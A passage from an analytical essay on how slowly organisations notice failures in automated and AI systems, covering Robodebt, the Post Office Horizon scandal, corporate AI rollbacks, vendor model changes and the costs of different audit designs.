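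Social Services paid a law firm, Clayton Utz, for another opinion in 2018. The firm's draft, sent in August, cast doubt on the scheme's legality. Nobody asked for a final version or told the minister, and the scheme kept issuing debts for more than a year.

The prospect of a court ruling finally ended the scheme. In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged a debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt within days, and the royal commission concluded that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. In March the government's own lawyers warned that Masterton would probably win. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that the averaging method was unlawful. The opinion took five more weeks to reach the minister, who on 19 November announced the end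 of debts based solely on averaging.

#### Who knew, and who avoided finding out

The Federal Court of Australia had much less evidence about these events when it decided *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* in 2021. It held that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but found little to show that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The judge wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

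The royal commission, which could question the officials and read their correspondence, found a good deal of deliberate concealment. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It said neither case should go to prosecutors, because key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

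The two bodies asked different questions, so being cleared of corruption does not mean someone handled the warnings well. But the change between 2021 and 2026 shows that outsiders can infer little from a long delay, because the same four years looked like ignorance to a judge who had only part of the record.

Some of the people in charge were misinformed. A minister who took office in December 2017 was told that the scheme's legal basis was sound. A new head of Human Services asked her chief lawyer more than once, by her own account, whether the scheme was lawful, and the lawyer assured her it was. Others seem to have avoided learning too much. The royal commission accepted that Wilson did not know in 2015 that averaging would go ahead, but found that she had held back from asking closely about it, partly because the minister at the time wanted the proposal to proceed.

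Staff who did the work could detect the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported it to her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, then to her directors, and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The royal commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 people. It promised to refund the money and paid another A$112 million in a first settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to SBS, about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment. The mothers of two young men told the royal commission that their sons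 had taken their own lives after the government pursued them under the scheme.

### Twenty years of Horizon

Subpostmasters run most British post offices as independent business people. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than was in the till, the Post Office generally expected subpostmasters to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

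A 2019 High Court judgment describes a bug in Horizon that could create a false shortfall. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. She appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents over the previous five years. Staff had corrected most of them individually at the time, which helped to hide the common cause.

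The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses and gains. It also found that some Post Office employees, both senior and junior, knew or at least should have known that the system could make such errors. The Post Office still continued to treat its data as accurate.

"Knew or should have known" doesn't distinguish managers who knew about the faults from managers who should have found them but didn't. After mid-2013, it is hard to believe that the Post Office simply didn't know. In July of that year, forensic accountants it had hired reported two bugs that had affected 76 branches. The same month, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped most of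 its prosecutions, but it did not tell people who had already been convicted about Clarke's warning, and it spent years fighting the subpostmasters' lawsuit.

Subpostmasters had complained about Horizon from the beginning, but their complaints carried little weight because someone who had stolen money would also blame the computer. Many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. Each complaint therefore looked like an isolated excuse, while guilty pleas seemed to be further proof that Horizon was reliable. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

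In December 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay 555 subpostmasters £58 million, and days later the High Court ruled that bugs in its Horizon software had caused false shortfalls. The BBC puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 900. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

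Many subpostmasters who were not prosecuted still paid back money that had never gone missing. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that more than £1.2 billion had gone to 9,100 people by about October 2025, or about £132,000 each. In June 2026, a parliamentary committee called for ministers to settle the remaining claims by the end of the year and for Fujitsu to make an interim payment at once, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending any charges, and that the report would be published in September 2026 at the earliest.

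In both of the slow cases, people close to the work had good evidence of the faults before the launch or soon after, but it either never reached senior people or reached someone who didn't want it. So the main problem wasn't a lack of understanding inside, which favours Doctorow's second explanation, indifference, over the first. But these cases may make indifference look more common than it is, because managers who never suspected anything leave no damning emails, and a government is less likely to spend years investigating them.

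### Does the lag depend on who pays?

Knight and Horizon fit the hypothesis closely. Knight lost its own money through its error and stopped within the hour. The Post Office spent two decades collecting money from people whom its Horizon software wrongly showed to be in debt.

Another example is Zillow, an American property website that began buying houses directly from their owners in 2018, relying on software to predict resale prices. A company can lose money this way even if its predictions are right on average. If it values half of all houses $10,000 too high and the other half $10,000 too low, owners who know what their houses are worth will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company will overpay for every house it buys.

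The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had made its offers more generous that year after falling behind its buying targets. By then it had cut the value of its unsold houses by $304 million in one quarter and announced that it would close its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than expected. Zillow took months to discover the problem, compared with minutes at Knight, largely because a house takes months to renovate and sell.

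MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency began using in October 2013 to look for fraud, is a less clear case. The software compared claimants' records with employers', sometimes by spreading a worker's pay evenly over weeks in which they had not worked, much as Robodebt did later. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could classify their claims as fraudulent. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, which gave the agency a strong financial reason to leave the system alone.

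In the agency's later review, 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part (Robert Charette, IEEE Spectrum, 2018). Employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. Still, 44 percent is a very high error rate for work that a person has looked at, and automation bias may be part of the reason.

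Michigan stopped making findings automatically in August 2015, four months after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. Although the errors brought in money for the state, the lag was 22 months, much closer to Zillow's than to Horizon's. Compensation took until 2022, when the state agreed to pay $20 million after its Supreme Court allowed victims to claim damages.

Epic, which makes software for patient records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a score meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the score against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, starting in December 2018. At the threshold they tested, it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the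 2,552 with sepsis. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the score was higher for the patient with sepsis 63 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 percent, and Epic had promised 76 to 83 percent in its own documents. Neither Epic nor the hospital lost money in any obvious way from the score's poor performance.

Doctors diagnosed and treated most of the sepsis patients whom Epic's score missed, which unintentionally hid its weakness. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the score flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, so it added little even where it worked. Epic disputed the study's method, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The researchers could test the score without a lawsuit because the hospital already recorded who had developed sepsis. Any hospital with a few good statisticians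 could have run the same test earlier.

#### Two cases that break the hypothesis

England's 2020 school exam grades are a clear exception. The pandemic prevented the exams from taking place, so the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. The results came out on 13 August, and about 39 percent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Students bore the entire loss, and some lost university places. The government abandoned the model four days later, on 17 August.

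The model was not clearly less accurate than the teachers. Under the teachers' grades, about 38 percent of entries got an A or A*, compared with about 25 percent the year before, so many of those grades were probably too generous. But ministers acknowledged within four days that the results were unacceptable, even though the errors had cost the government nothing.

eBay's search advertising, which cost more than it brought in, is the opposite exception. The company bore the whole loss and had excellent data, but it kept spending until its economists ran an experiment, because the usual figures showed a high return.

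Robodebt is also partly an exception. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff, and it became clear that the scheme would never achieve the promised savings. The scheme continued even though these problems were costing its operator money. The savings were already in the government's budget, and an official who reported the shortfall would have had to explain where else to find the money.

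Who bears the loss therefore matters, but two other conditions seem to matter at least as much. Somebody who suffers the loss has to be able to recognise it as an error, and that person needs either the power to stop the system or enough credibility to persuade someone who can. eBay's managers had the power but couldn't recognise the loss. Subpostmasters knew they had not taken the money, but the Post Office didn't believe them. The students of 2020 could compare the model's grade with a teacher's, and hundreds of thousands of them learned their results on the same morning, with parents and newspapers ready to take up their complaints.

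This explanation fits the cases better partly because it was formed after them, and eight cases are too few to test it. It differs from the original hypothesis in what it predicts for the insurer. The original hypothesis implies that the AI's wrong refusals will last for years, since they save the firm money, and that its overpayments will surface soon. Under the new explanation, small overpayments could last as long as the refusals unless there is an audit, even though the insurer bears the whole loss. They don't show up in the firm's accounts, and the families that receive them are unlikely to complain.

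## Companies that gave work to AI, 2023 to 2026

Courts and inquiries have examined few of the companies that gave work to AI in the past three years. Most of the evidence on what managers at these companies believed comes from their statements to reporters, usually made after a problem became public.

| Company | What its managers expected | What contradicted them | Time until they changed course |
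|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | AI that had the design requirements would produce high quality | Poor results from automated checks, by Ford's account | Unknown |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | A voice bot would make 45 jobs unnecessary | Staff and their union, who said calls were rising | About a month |
| Klarna | A chatbot could do most customer service as well as people | Lower quality, by its chief executive's account | About 15 months |
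| Deloitte Australia | Unknown | An academic who recognised an invented reference | About three months |

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, which measures the problems owners have in a car's first three months. The day before, Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, told reporters that Ford had "mistakenly" thought it would get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* reports that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to reprogram AI tools that were performing poorly.

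Some news sites reported this as a story about AI replacing engineers. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) said that Ford had fired many of its engineers in favour of AI, and *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) also described layoffs. Ford's statements don't support these accounts. In one, reproduced in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz), Ford said that the specialists came "through internal promotions or new talent". According to SupplyChainBrain, many were former employees and others came from suppliers. TechSpot reports that experienced engineers had left before much of their knowledge was added to the AI's training data, but doesn't explain why they left. Ford evidently relied more on automated checks as it lost experienced people, but there is no good evidence that it dismissed these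 350 to replace them with AI.

Ford's managers also knew that quality was poor. *Ford Admits It Faces Years of Trouble* (24/7 Wall St., 2022) reports that in December 2022 the chief executive, Jim Farley, told retired Ford engineers that fixing it would take several years. By mid-2024 recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Managers took longer to trace part of the problem to the automated checks. The chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said Ford had relied on these checks more and more without getting the results it wanted, but he didn't say when managers realised this.

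It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the decline or how much the veterans contributed to the recovery. Executives also blamed pandemic supply problems and teams that worked in isolation. Ford (2026) says it merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams in 2023 and replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment, which it credits to better software. Ford still uses AI, with a vision system in 33 plants and more than 100,000 added AI-driven software tests.

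The ranking covers only new cars, and Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, so it will take a few more years to find out whether the cars Ford builds now are more durable.

### Call volumes at the Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It said a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

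Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose staff answer 50,000 calls a week. The bot takes over 2,000 of them, but a fault in the bank's app brings in 3,000 new ones. Staff now answer 51,000 calls, though they would have had 53,000 without the bot. To plan its staffing, the bank needed to forecast total calls as well as the number the bot would handle.

The managers had misjudged how many people they still needed. Nothing in the dispute shows that the bot gave customers wrong answers, which would have been much harder to notice than a staff shortage, because a shortage causes queues within days. The 45 employees were also still there to describe the queues and had a union to take up their case, whereas the hypothetical insurer has already dismissed its 55 handlers.

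### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its chatbot had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that problems took less than two minutes to resolve instead of 11.

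In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna started recruiting people again. A spokesperson quoted in *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) said the company needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases" and had hired a "small number" of them directly. Klarna kept its chatbot, which the company estimated was doing the work of 853 agents in late 2025.

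The good scores of 2024 don't rule out a decline. Suppose 95 percent of customers have simple questions, and the chatbot raises their average rating from 4.4 to 4.5 out of 5. The other 5 percent have complicated problems, and their rating drops from 4.0 to 2.1. The overall average stays at 4.38.

Klarna hasn't published the evidence that changed Siemiatkowski's mind. His remark about cost suggests that managers accepted some loss of quality, but they may have found out only later how large it was.

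### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025 an Australian government department received a review that Deloitte had written for about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that penalises jobseekers who break the rules for benefits. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that it cited a colleague's book that he had never heard of. The book didn't exist, and the review also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt.

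By early October Deloitte had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department had published a new version with more than a dozen references removed. That version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, but Deloitte did not publicly say the model had caused the errors.

Deloitte's own checks had missed the false references, and so had the department. At ten minutes each, one person could have looked up all of the review's 140 or so references in about three days, so checking them was practical. Rudge hardly had to check anything to spot the false ones, because he knew the field.

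Proving that a cited book was invented is also unusually easy. The department said the corrections did not change the review's findings or recommendations, while Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on such foundations. Somebody would have to redo a good part of the review to settle that disagreement. A consultant's report that reached the same conclusions by reasoning poorly from real sources would probably not have made the news.

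### Successes that researchers measured

The evidence is better where researchers could compare work done with AI and without it, and some of it favours AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. It introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour.

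Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better with the AI assistant. Agents who had two months on the job and used it did as well as agents who had more than six months and didn't. Customers were politer and asked to speak to a manager less often. But the most skilled and experienced agents gained only a little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly, which managers would have missed if they looked only at the average.

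The assistant used an early model, and a person still sent every reply, so the study can't show what happens when a firm replaces its agents. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested something closer to replacement. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire in every group. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work, and 17 percent more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, so a firm that relied on their judgment instead of an experiment would have rejected the better method.

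A more recent success comes from radiology, Doctorow's main example. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two, which reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

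The new system could have missed cancers without anyone noticing for a year or two, so the researchers counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer such cancers with AI to 18 percent more. This met the trial's standard, which allowed at most 20 percent more. Because the hospitals kept their radiologists, the trial is better evidence for the second-opinion arrangement that Doctorow recommends than for the sales pitch he attacks.

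### When the supplier changes the system

An insurer could run a trial like this and still get poor work later, because its vendor may change the AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice explained how its service got worse without its tests showing the decline.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that affected its models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server, at first affecting 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's incident log, *Model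 output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, and the company had relied too much on noisy tests. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

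At first, when 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong server, a test could have revealed little. If Claude normally passed 80 percent of 1,000 test tasks but only 60 percent of those misrouted, its score would have fallen by 0.16 points, while chance alone could have moved it by roughly 2.5 points either way. Some users could see the problem much more clearly, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the first. A few people therefore got poor answers all afternoon. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

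The second decline came in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in products built on Claude. One reduced Claude Code's reasoning effort, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Another was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep doing so on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

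Each change reached different users at different times, so their complaints again varied widely. The underlying model had not changed, so a firm that tested it through the API, which connects other companies' software directly to the model, would have found nothing wrong. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users waited seven weeks for an explanation and meanwhile assumed they were at fault.

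Anthropic's engineers know Claude better than most managers know their products, and they had thousands of vocal users, but they still needed weeks both times. An insurer whose customers can't judge its decisions would probably need longer.

#### Changes that only look like a decline

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 to 2 percent.

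The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that neither result meant GPT-4 had become less capable. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure. The test of prime numbers had included only primes. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out whether a number was prime.

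A change in behaviour can still hurt a customer even when the model's judgment is as good as ever. If the insurer's payment software expects a plain number and the new model adds a currency sign, payments could stop, though the insurer would at least find out that morning.

#### Changes in the cases

The work can also change while the model stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020. Covid patients had fevers and other signs that resembled sepsis, so the software was raising too many false alarms.

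Staff acted on these alarms within weeks because each one interrupted somebody. The same software also missed most sepsis cases, but nobody established this until researchers checked the records. Similarly, the insurer would soon notice if a new roofing material made the AI send every claim to a reviewer. If the material made the AI refuse every claim, reviewers would see only the refusals they happened to check.

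### Checking which model a vendor runs

Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand. Customers mostly have to trust suppliers on such claims. Researchers have looked for ways to check whether a vendor has substituted a different model without telling customers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts many times to the vendor and to a copy of the model that is known to be genuine. A language model's answers vary, so the method compares whole sets of answers. It measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting matching characters, and calculates

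D = (average similarity among genuine answers) + (average similarity among the vendor's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, D should be about zero. If answers within each set have a similarity of 0.6 but answers from different sets have a similarity of 0.5, D is 0.2. The researchers then shuffle all the answers into two random groups thousands of times to see how often chance produces a D that large.

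With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77 percent against the changes the researchers tried, such as compressed versions of a model. They then tested 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models, each a particular model from a particular provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released. Different settings or a bug could explain the difference, and it doesn't show that any provider cheated or that the answers were worse.

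The test requires a genuine copy of the model, which Meta publishes but OpenAI and Anthropic don't. Their customers could save some answers on the first day and compare later answers with those, but that would show only that something had changed.

Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a dishonest vendor could substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. If it did this for one request in ten, D would be a hundred times smaller, and the test would need roughly a hundred times as many answers. They found that lightly compressed models are also hard to detect from text alone. As an alternative, they examine special hardware that can certify which model is running, but the vendor has to agree to use it.

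### What rehiring surveys count

Several surveys seem to show that companies often discover their AI can't do the work. The talent assessment company SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain in June and July 2026. Hong reports that 19 percent of the Americans said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to come back.

That figure is hard to believe. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19 percent would be some 30 million people. From January 2025 through October 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 announced American job cuts that employers attributed to AI. Many employers don't announce cuts or don't give AI as the reason, but this could hardly explain a roughly 170-fold difference. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or answered carelessly. SHL also sells the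 kind of staff assessment that it says would prevent these mistakes.

In a survey of American hiring managers, the recruitment company Robert Half found in July 2026 that 32 percent of those whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. Of these, 38 percent said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, but 39 percent cited growing demand, which does not suggest that the AI had failed.

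Careerminds, which helps companies manage layoffs, surveyed 600 human resources leaders in February 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, 36 percent of organisations that had made layoffs because of AI had already rehired for more than half of the jobs. People Matters adds that 52 percent rehired within six months and only 2 percent waited more than a year. These figures do not show that companies notice failures quickly, because Careerminds chose people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Hardly any of them could have waited longer than a year, and a company that takes three years to notice a failure would appear in the survey as having no regrets.

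Gartner expects that by 2029 companies will need to rehire 30 percent of the workers they replace with AI, often at a much higher cost (Tilo, 2026, *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*). Forrester says that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and expects companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*).

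None of these numbers measures how often failures go unnoticed, because a company has to notice a problem before it can regret it or rehire to fix it. Suppose 100 firms replace staff with AI and 32 later reinstate the jobs because the AI's work was poor. The AI may have failed at only those 32 firms, or it may have failed at 80, with 48 still unaware. The survey result would be 32 percent either way. Telling the two cases apart would require checking the AI's work at the 68 firms that didn't rehire, and none of these surveys did that.

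## Ways a firm can find out, and what they cost

A firm can look for a decline itself instead of waiting for something to force it to rehire. Each method avoids some of the mechanisms that hide poor work, and some are cheap. The cost estimates for the insurer assume that a claims handler costs $80,000 a year. Dismissing 55 handlers then saves $4.4 million, or the $3.4 million used earlier after subtracting the vendor's $1 million fee.

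### Random comparison groups and blind rechecks

The insurer could have three handlers decide one claim in twenty, chosen at random, without using AI. This would give it a comparison group as well as maintain the handlers' skills, and would cost $240,000 a year, or 7 percent of the saving. But the handlers would have to keep to the arrangement. Developers who wouldn't work without AI weakened METR's comparison, and a handler who secretly used a chatbot would make this one unreliable.

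Random assignment makes the groups comparable but doesn't reveal which decisions were wrong. If the directors compare only complaints, they will still miss the families who never complain. Experts need to redo a sample of decisions from each group, including refusals. *Counting the Bandages* recommends auditing AI-assisted and unassisted work the same way, without telling the auditors which is which. If the experts also decide each claim before they see the decision on file, automation bias can't affect them, but they still can't judge a claim about a roof that nobody photographed.

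The United States already runs a large audit of this kind. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how states check food benefits by drawing a random sample of recipient households every month. Auditors reread the files, interview the households again and collect new evidence. The federal government uses the results to estimate how much each state overpays and underpays. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. This gives states a strong reason to reduce errors, but it also gives them a reason to underreport errors, since their own auditors do the reviews. The payment error rate also leaves out families whom a state wrongly turned away.

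### The price of an audit

Detecting a rise in serious errors from 2 to 3 percent takes about 3,800 files from each group. If an outside expert charges $60 an hour and spends two hours on each file, reviewing all 7,600 costs $912,000, or 27 percent of one year's saving.

In the earlier example, the extra errors turn the saving into a loss of $2.6 million a year. Suppose the directors think there is an even chance that errors have risen this much, and that detecting the rise through an audit would let them stop the project a year sooner. If the audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, it is worth about $1 million on average, barely more than it costs. Directors could decline it for sound financial reasons, although the calculation leaves out the harm to the families.

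The directors may not know what a serious error costs the firm. *Counting the Bandages* suggests calculating a break-even cost by dividing the saving by the number of extra errors. For the insurer, that is $3.4 million divided by 500, or $6,800 per serious error. If the directors are confident that a serious error costs more than that, they know that 500 more of them would wipe out the saving.

Two other designs are much cheaper. In one, an AI reviewer reads all 7,600 files at 50 cents each, and experts read only the one in ten that it flags. In the other, the insurer has its AI decide 3,800 claims that its former handlers decided. Experts read only the claims on which the AI and the handler disagree, because errors that both made don't affect the difference between their error rates. If the AI and the handlers disagree on 8 percent of claims, the experts might find 95 serious errors by the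 AI and 57 by the handlers.

| Audit design | Files that experts read | Cost | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recheck old and new files | 7,600 | $912,000 | 80% |
| AI reviewer reads the files, experts check what it flags | 760 | $95,000 | 70%, if it catches 80% of serious errors in both groups |
| AI decides old claims again, experts check disagreements | 304 | $38,000 | 87% |

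The cheapest design tests the AI on last year's claims. It needs only the old files, so even a firm that has dismissed its handlers can use it. But this year's claims may be different, and somebody has to remove the handlers' notes from the files, because the notes would give the AI the answer.

### Planted errors

A firm can test the people who check the work by planting errors in it. Airports have long used a version of this method. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software that adds fictional images of guns and other threats to the X-ray pictures baggage screeners see. The software records whether the screeners respond, so an airport can measure its detection rate even though real threats almost never turn up.

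The regulator hoped that the fake threats would also make screeners more diligent. That is plausible, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and screeners otherwise get little feedback. But a better score on fake threats doesn't prove that screeners find more real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images look artificial. A screener might learn to recognise that artificial look instead of the guns.

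The insurer could take claims that experts have already checked, reverse the decisions and return the files to its reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to stop the letters going out. It would need about 180 of these planted errors in each of two periods to detect a fall in the catch rate from 41 to 27 percent. At half an hour of an expert's time each, the 360 errors would cost about $11,000. The test would cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

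### Indian weaving mills

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran an experiment with firms that had paid little attention to measuring quality. The researchers offered free consulting to 66 textile firms in western India, and 17 accepted. The experiment covered 28 of these firms' cotton-weaving plants. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. At randomly chosen plants, the consultants stayed four more months to help introduce 38 management practices. A large part of this work was quality control, which required plants to record each defect and analyse the records by shift, loom and design.

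According to Innovation Growth Lab, the plants that received the extra help cut defects by about a third. Their productivity rose by 16.6 percent and their annual profit by about $325,000. The consultants would normally have charged about $250,000, and at that price the work would have paid for itself in about nine months. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few plants, and an earlier draft put the productivity gain at 11 percent.

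Many of the firms had said they didn't need quality control because their quality was as good as that of other local firms. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* suggests that firms which didn't measure defects didn't expect measuring them to raise profits. This is good evidence for the critics' second premise, that managers can be wrong about their own operations. It is weaker evidence that measuring alone improves quality, because the researchers needed defect counts from the other plants too. The gain probably came from acting on the figures and from the many other changes.

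### Cases followed to the end

The insurer may discover some errors only later. If it records which version of the AI made each decision, it can trace a refusal that a court overturns 18 months later to the right version. Keeping these records costs almost nothing, but it doesn't help the insurer find wrong refusals that nobody contests.

Lenders can learn about their refusals by approving a few of the applicants they would normally reject and seeing who repays. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) tested a method of this kind on two datasets, one of which contained credit scores. The method corrected biased estimates, but only in the long run. For one group with 1,080 cases, the estimate was still wrong when the data ran out.

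The insurer would have to send surveyors to a random sample of refused claims, because paying the claims wouldn't show whether a storm had damaged the roofs. At $500 a visit, inspecting 240 refused claims would cost $120,000. If 24 percent of refusals were wrong, the margin of error would be about five points either way. The directors couldn't calculate the old rate this way, since most owners will have repaired last year's roofs, but they might find 24 percent unacceptable whatever the old rate was.

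### Complaints that bypass the managers responsible

The managers who bought the AI have little reason to pass on complaints about it. The insurer could send complaints and its reviewers' reports to an auditor who answers to the board. The auditor would see them all and could also spot a pattern, which subpostmasters couldn't do when the Horizon helpline told each of them that nobody else was having problems.

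A report also shows the auditor where to look. Suppose the AI gets 30 percent of the claims involving one policy clause wrong, and a reviewer reports that it misreads the clause. An expert could read 20 of those claims for $2,400 and would find six errors on average. But the auditor needs the authority to order the check. Colleen Taylor's warning about Robodebt reached the head of the department, and the scheme still continued.

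### AI reviewers and the mistakes they share

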